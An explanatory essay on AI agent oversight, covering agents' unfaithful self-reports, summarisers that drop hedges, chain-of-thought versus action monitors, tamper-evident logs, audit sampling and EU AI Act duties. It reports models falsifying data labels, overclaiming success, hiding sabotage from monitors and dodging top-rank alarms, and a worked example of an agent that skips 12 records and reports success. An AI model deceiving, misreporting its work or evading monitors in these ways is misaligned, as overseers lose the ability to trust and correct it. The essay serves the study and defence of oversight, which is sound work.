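| Label | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain error | Counting 14 tasks instead of ten | A record that contradicts the statement |
| Omission | Not mentioning that the search tool was down | A record of the missing fact, and a reason to think that the reader needed it |
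| Favourable wording | Promising that a plugin "should start normally" after a test with a stand-in for the real program | A gap between what the check established and what a reader would conclude |
| Deliberate deception | Falsifying data and repeating the falsehood when asked | Signs that the model had the correct information and that the false statement served an aim |

Omission is the hardest to judge from the report alone, because all reports leave things out. A report that leaves out 50 routine clicks helps the reader, but it may mislead them if it also leaves out one failed test.

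An agent's confession is weak evidence of deception because models often agree with a user who complains firmly. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked the records behind each withdrawn claim. They couldn't settle 56 of the 395 claims they started with, even though the agent had admitted or corrected every one.

A report can also give a wrong verdict while describing the facts honestly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* counted one of Codex CLI's messages as an overclaim because the agent claimed to have finished when no hidden test passed. In the same message, the agent disclosed that its own tests were failing because a software package was missing. Someone who reads only the first line would be misled, because the disclosure comes later.

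Experiments can give better evidence of intent by changing the model's reasons to mislead. Apollo Research, whose results OpenAI includes in the card, gave models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo then ran Astra 20,000 more times with a prompt that explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of models. Astra falsified nothing, although the earlier rate would have produced about 34 cases.

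The false labels disappeared when the consequences changed, which suggests they weren't random slips. But a prompt that stresses accuracy could also make a model more careful. Astra's responses to the follow-up questions are harder to explain as carelessness, because it sometimes repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

### When a second model writes the summary

Products often put a second model between the agent and its overseer to shorten the record or translate it into plain language. This removes the agent's control over the wording, but the second model can introduce faults of its own.

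One problem is that hedges disappear as findings pass between agents. In the silent audio case, an agent asked a helper agent to investigate, and the helper suggested that a component *might* not be receiving sound. In the final report, this became the claim that the component "doesn't carry audio data". Yang and colleagues didn't count how often a hedge disappears between two agents, but unsupported causes of this kind made up 7% of the disputed claims. The chance of losing a hedge grows with each retelling. If each model in a chain had an 80% chance of keeping a given "might", the word would survive three summaries only about half the time. The Uruzgan screeners' messages went through a similar chain.

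A summariser can also report a failure as a success. Digital Applied (2026) describes a test by Anthropic in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. A team that saves money by having an older model write its summaries could lose most of the newer models' improvement.

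A summariser with the same blind spots as the agent may repeat the agent's mistake and appear to confirm it independently. Confident language can also sway models that grade agents. Yang and colleagues recount a case from earlier research in which a model that simulated the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success, which raised its grades but not its accuracy. Graders aren't always swayed this easily. In another experiment they discuss, a fixed persuasive answer with no relevant content won less than 1% of comparisons.

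The second model's instructions make a large difference. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same reports and records in two ways. In one, they asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. In the other, called FaithDetector, the model had to pick out each claim, compare it with the records and look for the kinds of fault the researchers had found earlier.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
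|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The published rates imply that about one in five of the 2,356 claims was unfaithful, and that FaithDetector missed roughly 60 of these while the simple question missed nearly 200. These figures assume the researchers' labels are correct. A false claim that both the people and the model overlooked would count as a success, and Yang and colleagues warn that the two may make the same errors.

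FaithDetector could also be too strict. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file, as that command normally does. The records showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded, which the researchers accepted as enough evidence for the agent's claim. FaithDetector raised an alarm because the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards.

Some records now have to be translated before people can read them. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) cite an OpenAI report on an incident in which agents misbehaved. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, presumably because readers would have found the original hard to follow. With both versions available, a specialist can dispute the translation.

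### What should a monitor read?

A monitoring model can read an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. The chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. In December 2025, OpenAI published a way to compare these three views, with 13 evaluations in 24 simulated environments. One model does a task, and a monitoring model answers a question about what the first one did.

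The evaluations come in three types, which *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) also describes:

- *Intervention.* Researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process.* The model solves a problem that has only a few possible routes, and the monitor has to say which route it took.
- *Outcome-property.* Researchers can measure some feature of the result, such as whether the code cheats on its tests, and the monitor looks for evidence of it.

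OpenAI's score is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

In these tests, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. They also did better when the model had written more reasoning. But in a 2026 simulation where OpenAI told models to sabotage its systems and hide this from the monitor, the monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better.

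| What the monitor read | Ordinary tests | Hidden sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Much better than actions only | Worst |
| Actions only | Worst | Much better than reasoning only |
| Both | Much better than actions only | Almost no successful evasion, with a monitor set to flag readily |

I think the two results are compatible because the monitors had to answer different questions. Most of the ordinary tests concern why a model did something, and two models can take the same action for different reasons. If a model does badly on a test, its answers alone won't show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. But sabotage such as switching off a monitor has to appear somewhere in the model's commands, however innocent the reasoning looks.

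Reading both doesn't guarantee success. In one sabotage run, Astra described a harmful change as a permitted test while also doing genuine work, and the monitor accepted the description. OpenAI's regular monitoring system also has to rank its alarms, and Astra sometimes avoided the top rank, the one that pages the security team. A lower-ranked alarm may come too late to stop the harmful action.

Final answers can omit information that the reasoning contains. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next word. With more passes, one small model's final answers sometimes got shorter and stopped mentioning a hint that had influenced them, although its reasoning still mentioned it. These were hand-picked examples, and the paper doesn't treat them as evidence of concealment. But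 a monitor that saw only the final answer would have missed the mention of the hint.

In real use, the value of a monitor also depends on what people would have found without it. According to AI News' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks*, OpenAI's monitor found every incident its staff had reported and others they had missed. Nobody knows how many incidents both the monitor and the staff missed.

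### Why stated reasoning helps, and when it misleads

The main argument for reading a model's reasoning is that models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks. If a harmful plan takes many steps and the model can work them out only in writing, the plan has to appear in the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls reasoning monitorable if a monitor can use it to tell whether the model is taking dangerous actions. Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, which means the text reflects how the model reached its decision. An incomplete account may still be enough to catch a dangerous action.

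A model's reasoning can also show whether it overlooked a limit or disregarded it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking exercises and watched whether it attacked targets outside the exercise. In one version, Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs, according to the card. In a sample of the runs most likely to provoke this, Astra's reasoning always covered which targets were in scope, so it hadn't simply overlooked the limit. But the reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment might be a simulation, which it was. The institute can't yet tell how much this influenced Astra's behavior.

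Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test.

- A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification. Researchers can plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- Writing may help the model compute without the words describing the computation. Researchers can alter or remove parts of the text and see whether performance drops as it should.
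- The text may carry a hidden code in its choice of words. Researchers can reword it while keeping the meaning, and a drop in performance suggests that the exact words mattered.

Astra seems to have done the first of these when answering some of OpenAI's health questions. A patient's stated opinion shifted its answers, but its reasoning gave medical grounds that looked independent of that opinion. More reasoning didn't fix this. In an impossible coding task, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but a model that has convinced itself of a false account can still mislead a monitor.

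Stated reasoning is also becoming a less complete record. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning gave monitors less information than Sol's, mostly because Astra wrote less of it and sometimes almost none. Astra can also do many more tasks without any written reasoning. When users told models to follow a rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra did so in 60.9% of medium-length cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with this much control could in principle hide what it is thinking, though Davies and Bearman stress that a model with this ability won't necessarily use it.

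Sources disagree about how worrying this is. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning for a hard task inside ordinary text, and concludes that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also argues that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* calls both inferences unjustified, and suggests that some of the good behaviour may be a warning sign. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, has also expressed concern. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he said that the company's strategy against misaligned models relies on monitorability, which "has no good substitute now".

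Developers could make a model's reasoning look better by penalising bad thoughts during training, but this may teach the model to leave out those thoughts and keep the behaviour. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. Outsiders mostly have to take such statements on trust. Davies and Bearman audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that no company covered all five indicators they consider important, although each indicator appeared in at least one company's disclosures.

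### The case for letting agents report on themselves

An overseer who relied only on logs and ignored what agents say about their work would lose a lot of useful information. A report takes a minute to read, and even a flawed one can direct the overseer to the right part of a log. Most of the 435 reports in the sample had no claim that Yang and colleagues could show to be unfaithful.

Self-reports can also contain facts that are missing from a log of events. A log may record that the theatre's agent merged two entries, but not that it was guessing, had considered asking, or had assumed that no two people at one address would share an initial. Those facts would lead the manager to the Martins. An agent's account of its doubts may be inaccurate, but the manager can check the entries it points to.

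Asking a model to report failures may help. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, programming tasks that it couldn't complete because one test contradicted the others. A separate program reran the original tests and logged every change to the files, so the model couldn't tamper with the evidence. When the instructions included the sentence "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the task "done" in four of 12 runs, though it still disclosed the failing tests in its report. It didn't hide a failure in any of the 36 runs across three versions of the instructions.

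This evidence is encouraging but limited. None of the 36 runs had a hidden failure, but the true rate on these tasks could still be as high as about 8%. The tasks were small, the contradiction was easy to see, and half of the runs without the sentence also put the model under more pressure to finish.

Improvements between model generations suggest that developers can test and train for honest reporting. But an agent that loses points for every false claim can avoid the penalty by claiming very little. Yang and colleagues therefore propose keeping the work fixed and comparing three reports of it: one that overstates, one that is accurate, and one so hedged that it hides real progress. All three should get the same credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well for honesty. The researchers haven't yet tested whether this training works, and they warn that an agent trained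 against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it.

A good score on an honesty test is also less reassuring if the model recognises the test. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be under evaluation. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

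## How should logs, summaries and alerts be built?

An overseer needs a way to check an agent's account of its work. Suppose a furniture shop asks an agent to move its 1,200 customer records from an old database to a new one. The new database rejects 12 of them because they have no postcode. The agent turns on a setting that skips rejected records and deletes those 12 from its working file. It then checks that the file and the new database both hold 1,188 records, and reports success.

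### One run, three accounts

The final report reads: "I've moved all your customer records and verified the result." An owner who sees only this will find no error.

A step summary might read: "Exported 1,200 records. Converted them to the new format. Imported them and resolved validation errors. Verified that the counts match." The owner now knows that something went wrong during the import and could ask how the agent resolved it. But the summary still omits the missing customers, and the matching counts make asking seem less urgent.

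A fuller account links each claim to the log and to the databases themselves:

| The agent's claim | The log | The databases |
|---|---|---|
| Exported 1,200 records | The export returned 1,200 rows | The old database holds 1,200 customer numbers |
| Resolved validation errors | The new database rejected 12 rows without postcodes, and the agent turned on "skip invalid rows" | 12 of the old customer numbers are missing from the new database |
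| Verified that the counts match | The agent compared the new database with a file from which it had deleted 12 rows | 1,200 records in the old one, 1,188 in the new one |

This version shows the missing customers, the decision to skip them and the flawed check, but it would not show an error in the contents. If the agent had put every mobile number in the fax field, all the counts would be the same, and only a comparison of the fields would reveal the mistake.

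Seven design choices could help the owner, but the evidence for them is uneven.

| Design choice | What the owner would get | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| A log the agent can't edit | The 12 rejections, whatever the agent writes later | Tested as software, but reading such a log did not improve people's answers |
| Claims linked to raw events | The log lines behind "resolved validation errors" | Tested with people, with mixed results |
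| Independent checks of the outcome | The 12 missing customer numbers | Common in benchmarks, little studied as an aid to overseers |
| Lists of assumptions, failed searches and steps not taken | "I assumed that records without postcodes could be left out" | Small tests with people, which didn't isolate the effect |
| Observation separate from interpretation | "12 rows have no postcode" instead of "12 invalid rows" | Only proposed |
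| Doubts that survive retelling | "These may be current customers" in the final report | Only proposed |
| A second reader who doesn't know the expected answer | Someone who counts the customers before reading "success" | Only proposed for agents, though researchers have tested related methods elsewhere |

### A log the agent cannot edit

If an agent can edit its log, the log is just another report. Engineers usually protect logs with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from some text, and any change to the text changes the fingerprint. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks whether an agent may use a tool, the hash of each row in the log depends on the row before it:

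$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1},\ i,\ r_i)$$

Here *r*ᵢ is the content of row *i*, and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone alters row 40, its hash no longer matches the value that went into row 41, and a checking program can report the break. Someone with full control of the log could recompute all the later hashes too. Storing the latest hash where that person can't change it guards against this.

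A hash chain protects only recorded events. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another such system, lists completeness as a non-goal. If the shop's agent keeps its own log and omits the 12 rejections, the chain will still be intact and the owner will learn nothing about them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that when the organisation running an agent also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust that organisation.

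*Hearsay* (2026) proposes keeping a second record of an agent's activity outside its harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its actions. The harness has to call the model to get anything done, so a separate process can record every request and reply in a ledger that the harness can't change. Two programs then compare the ledger with the harness's own record. One looks for omissions, which appear only in the ledger, and the other looks for inventions or rewrites, which appear only in the harness's record.

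Giving readers the ledger did not improve their answers. Most of what they cited from it was the agent's own words, and the ledger proves only that the agent produced them. The benefit therefore has to come from programs that compare the two records and show people the differences. The ledger also adds another system to run and a second copy of sensitive data. Because it sits between the harness and the model, it can't confirm what the new database stored.

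### Claims, records and results

According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), an auditor can check a claim such as "a person approves every external email" only if someone has specified the exact policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

Zhao illustrates this with an invented law firm whose agent emails documents. The agent keeps a log, an authorisation server records people's approvals, and a mail gateway records deliveries. For one email in March, all three records agree. For another, the agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window and the gateway shows a delivery, but the server has no approval. If the server's log is complete, that one email contradicts the claim. For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour, so an auditor can't decide either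 way.

Confirming a claim about every action takes evidence that the records cover every action, though a single exception can disprove it. If one customer number is missing at the furniture shop, the claim "all records moved" is false. To confirm that claim, the owner needs the full list from the old database, which the agent didn't write. The records also need enough detail. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents' permissions requires a log to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient.

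In *The Oversight Fallacy* (Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh suggest letting users click on part of an output to see the steps and reasoning behind it, so the owner doesn't have to search the log. But in the last Magentic-UI study, links and check marks didn't help people catch more wrong answers and seemed to make them more confident in the ones they missed. A check mark should therefore appear only when a program has compared the claim with a record that the agent didn't write. Links take work to build, and if a model chooses them, it may choose the most flattering evidence.

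The owner could find the 12 missing customers without reading any log, by querying for customer numbers that are in the old database but not in the new one. It's best to write such a check before the run, because an agent that designs its own check may design one that its work passes, as this one did. Someone needs access to both systems, though, and has to define success in advance, which is easy for a migration but hard for a market report.

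A correct outcome can also hide a bad method. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average speed for each fly and then average those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed. The researchers found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

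### What went wrong and what the agent left out

It is hard to tell what a tidy report leaves out, so it makes sense to ask for that information directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log an agent's rejected plans as well as its actions, and give users a way to inspect them.

Software can record many failures without the agent's help. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German engineering association VDE, summarises a draft international standard for AI logs. The draft calls for a record of each failed operation, any retries, the fallback the system used, and whether it notified the user. A log like that would include the 12 rejections and the setting that skipped them.

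Assumptions are harder because they don't produce an error code. If the agent assumed that customers without postcodes were out of date, only the agent could report that, and it might not. In a long list, forty harmless assumptions can hide the one that matters, so the shop could ask for only those that affect how many customers end up in the new database.

### Facts, readings and doubts

Separating facts from judgements lets a reader accept the fact and question the judgement. The owner can check the statement "12 rows have no postcode". Writing "12 invalid rows" instead adds a judgement that makes skipping them sound right, much as the word "flanking" made the strike at Uruzgan sound right.

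One task in the biology laboratory was to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher looked at a graph of the leg's speed with the cut-off between the two labels drawn across it, so he could see both the measurements and the rule. He also plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate. If the curves rose together, something had gone wrong earlier.

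Such graphs take up space, need an expert reader, and can still fail to reveal errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one. An agent that carelessly moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the graph still looks plausible.

Software could preserve doubts by attaching the original sentence and its source to every paraphrase. It would then be harder for "These may be current customers" to become "inactive customers" two summaries later. The same practice would expose added doubt, such as the "possible" that the Uruzgan pilot put in front of the screeners' reports of children. But if every line has a warning, people will stop reading them. A doubt is more useful when it comes with a way to settle it: "These may be current customers. Check whether they have ordered this year."

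Nobody appears to have tested either practice with people who oversee agents. The evidence that labels mislead and that doubts disappear is much stronger than the evidence that these practices work.

A second reader can help if the first reader's conclusion hasn't already influenced them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) advise overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to agree with an answer one has already seen. The shop's owner could give a colleague both databases and ask how many customers each holds, instead of asking them to confirm that the migration worked.

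If two readers each catch half of all errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. The second reader adds much less if both rely on the same summary, as with the screeners who all watched the same video. The method also takes extra staff time, and hiding the expected answer can mean hiding context that the reader needs. People may not welcome it either, since Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users can dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

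### Random audits and alerts

A company with thousands of runs can't give each one a second reader, so it has to choose which to read. One option is to choose at random. If a fraction *p* of runs is faulty, the probability that a random sample of *n* runs includes at least one faulty run is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If 2% of runs are faulty, a random sample of 50 has about a 64% chance of including at least one faulty run. To raise that chance to 95%, the auditor has to read 149 runs.

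These figures assume that the auditor recognises every faulty run. An auditor who recognises only half of them effectively faces a fault rate of 1%. The chance of finding at least one faulty run among 50 then drops to 39%, and a 95% chance requires checking 299 runs.

Alerts are a much faster way to find faults. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs, of which 200 are faulty, and its alert picks out 60% of the faulty runs and 3% of the sound ones. It will flag 414 runs, and 120 of those will be faulty. Here is what an auditor could expect from reading 50 runs from each group:

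| Where the 50 runs come from | Faulty runs, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 runs | 1 | 64% |
| The 414 flagged runs | 14.5 | Almost 100% |
| The 9,586 unflagged runs | 0.4 | 34% |

But an auditor who reads only flagged runs will never see the other 80 faulty ones, even after reading all 414, and can't tell whether the alert misses 40% of faults or 4%. To find out, the auditor has to read a random sample of unflagged runs, and in this example would need 358 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one fault. It makes sense to read flagged runs to find and fix problems, and to keep some time for a random sample of unflagged runs to test the alert.

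Random selection also helps when agents adapt. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could keep its bad behaviour there. Even an agent that has learned what sets off an alert can't predict which runs a fair random draw will pick.

Random audits are poor at finding very rare disasters, though. If one run in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 149 has about a 1.5% chance of including one. Audits are also slow. Passi and Singh describe a run of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, in which the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. At 240 words a minute, reading 149 records of that length would take about 75 hours.

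### Highlighting what the overseer has missed

A fixed alert takes no account of what the overseer already knows. Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, are trying to build one that does. In their simulation, a person watches four delivery drones on a screen with eight pieces of information about each, such as wind speed and whether the rotors work. A program learns by trial and error which of the 32 items to highlight. Its score at each moment is

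$$R = -\sum_j w_j\,|a_j - b_j| - H \times (\text{number of highlights})$$

where *a* is the true value of an item, *b* is what the person believes it to be, and *w* is its importance. The program loses points when the person is wrong about something important, and it also loses *H* points for every highlight, because highlights distract. A rotor's status has a weight of 100, and *H* is 500. If a person wrongly believes that a rotor works, the program loses 100 points at each step. A one-step highlight that corrects this belief is therefore worthwhile only if the person would otherwise have stayed wrong for more than five steps.

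In one simulated case, a drone met dangerous wind just as a failed rotor recovered. The program highlighted the rotor, then removed the highlight after the simulated person looked at the wind speed and then at the rotor. A fixed rule that highlighted every danger for five seconds might have kept drawing attention to the wind after the person had seen it. In other cases, the program failed to highlight important events.

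Klößner and colleagues haven't yet tested the program with real people. A second model predicts where the simulated person will look, and the simulation assumes that looking at a number means knowing it, though real people can look at a red icon without understanding it. A similar tool for agents' logs might highlight the rejected rows for an owner who had read only the final report, but it would need a good guess about what the owner already knew.

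### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better screens won't be enough, because extended use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operators practise, so they're least prepared when the machine fails and they have to take over.

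The argument also includes a feedback loop. Tired overseers approve confident, easy-to-read summaries without much thought. Training on those approvals produces more such summaries, which makes careful reading even rarer.

Much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from earlier automation, chatbots and people's own accounts of losing concentration. It makes it plausible that people overseeing agents lose skill, but it doesn't show how quickly or how much. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

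Their remedies include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and not letting people approve work if they benefit from its approval. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them. This could make random audits more informative. If an auditor finds faults in 1.2% of runs and catches 60% of planted errors, the true fault rate is probably nearer 2%, provided that the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. But if the auditor catches 12 of only 20 planted errors, that is consistent with a true catch rate from about 39% to 78%.

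Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this sort of measurement is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for performance reviews. Overseers who know the measure may also try to score well on it, for example by leaving a log open longer without reading it.

Passi and Singh focus more on who is responsible. They argue that companies treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving them the knowledge, information or control to do the job. They recommend that companies building agents make outputs traceable, give users clear controls to set before a run, and choose what to show according to the task and the user. They say organisations that use agents should insist on access to logs and independent reviews after an incident, and decide who can stop an agent or demand a rerun. These organisations should also give overseers time and training, and set up review by teams and the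 whole organisation as well as by individual users.

Passi and Singh suggest that an expert on a high-stakes task may need detailed traces, while a beginner may need alerts and simple summaries. Tailoring the view this way would reduce overload, but beginners would get the most curated view while being least able to notice what it left out. The full log should at least be available in one click.

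Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so their agreement isn't independent support. Both also argue for a set of measures without testing them. A small furniture shop could plant a few errors or ask for an outcome check, but it could hardly rotate overseers if the owner is the only one.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on logs and human oversight for systems that it classifies as high-risk. None of these rules applied yet in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets two starting dates:

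- 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education and employment
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws listed in Annex I

These amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

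Three articles matter most here.

- Article 12, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page, says that a high-risk system must technically allow automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor the system in use.
- The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the rules on human oversight. The system's provider must enable overseers to understand its limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The Act qualifies all this with "as appropriate and proportionate".
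- The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires something different.

A summary alone could not satisfy these duties. Articles 12 and 26 concern automatically recorded events, which a summary written afterwards by an agent doesn't replace. Article 14 doesn't prescribe what overseers must see, so a provider could perhaps make a summary their everyday view. But that summary would have to let overseers detect anomalies, which the furniture shop's final report would not do.

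Having logs may not settle much either, because the Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For other systems, as Zhao notes, Article 12 doesn't say which records would settle a particular claim. Technical standards should fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard on logging, covers which events to log, how to store and protect the logs, and privacy. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final in June 2026.

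Article 14 also includes a limited version of the second reader. At least two competent people must separately verify a remote biometric match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The rule doesn't require hiding the system's answer from them.

Many agents may fall outside these duties. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. The furniture shop's agent almost certainly wouldn't be. They also find that the Act requires providers to specify oversight measures but doesn't clearly oblige deployers to implement them. There is some room for disagreement on this, because Article 26 mentions deployers' freedom to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" those measures, which seems to assume that they will.

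### How much can a log keep?

A log that identifies the 12 missing customers contains personal data, and a full log of the migration would contain a copy of all 1,200 records. A thief could steal any extra copy, or an employee could misuse it. The draft standard that VDE summarises therefore doesn't call for keeping every log indefinitely, and it limits who may read, write or delete logs.

The volume of data adds to the problem. If each run produces 200 half-megabyte screenshots, 1,000 runs a day would produce about 18 terabytes of screenshots in six months. Many companies could afford the storage, but they would also have to search the screenshots, protect them and handle customers' requests to delete their data.

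As a compromise, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content of old rows after a set period but keeps the rows themselves. The hashes depend on fingerprints of the content instead of the content itself, so the chain still passes its checks. An auditor could confirm that the agent made a certain request and that the system allowed it, but could no longer read the details.

Fingerprints can leak information too. Someone who has the fingerprint of a postcode can compute the fingerprints of all possible postcodes and look for a match, unless the software mixed in a secret value first.

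Erasure also limits what an audit can establish. Once the details are erased, the owner might still be able to prove that the new database rejected 12 records but could not find out whose they were. A company that plans random audits therefore has to draw and read its sample before the content expires.
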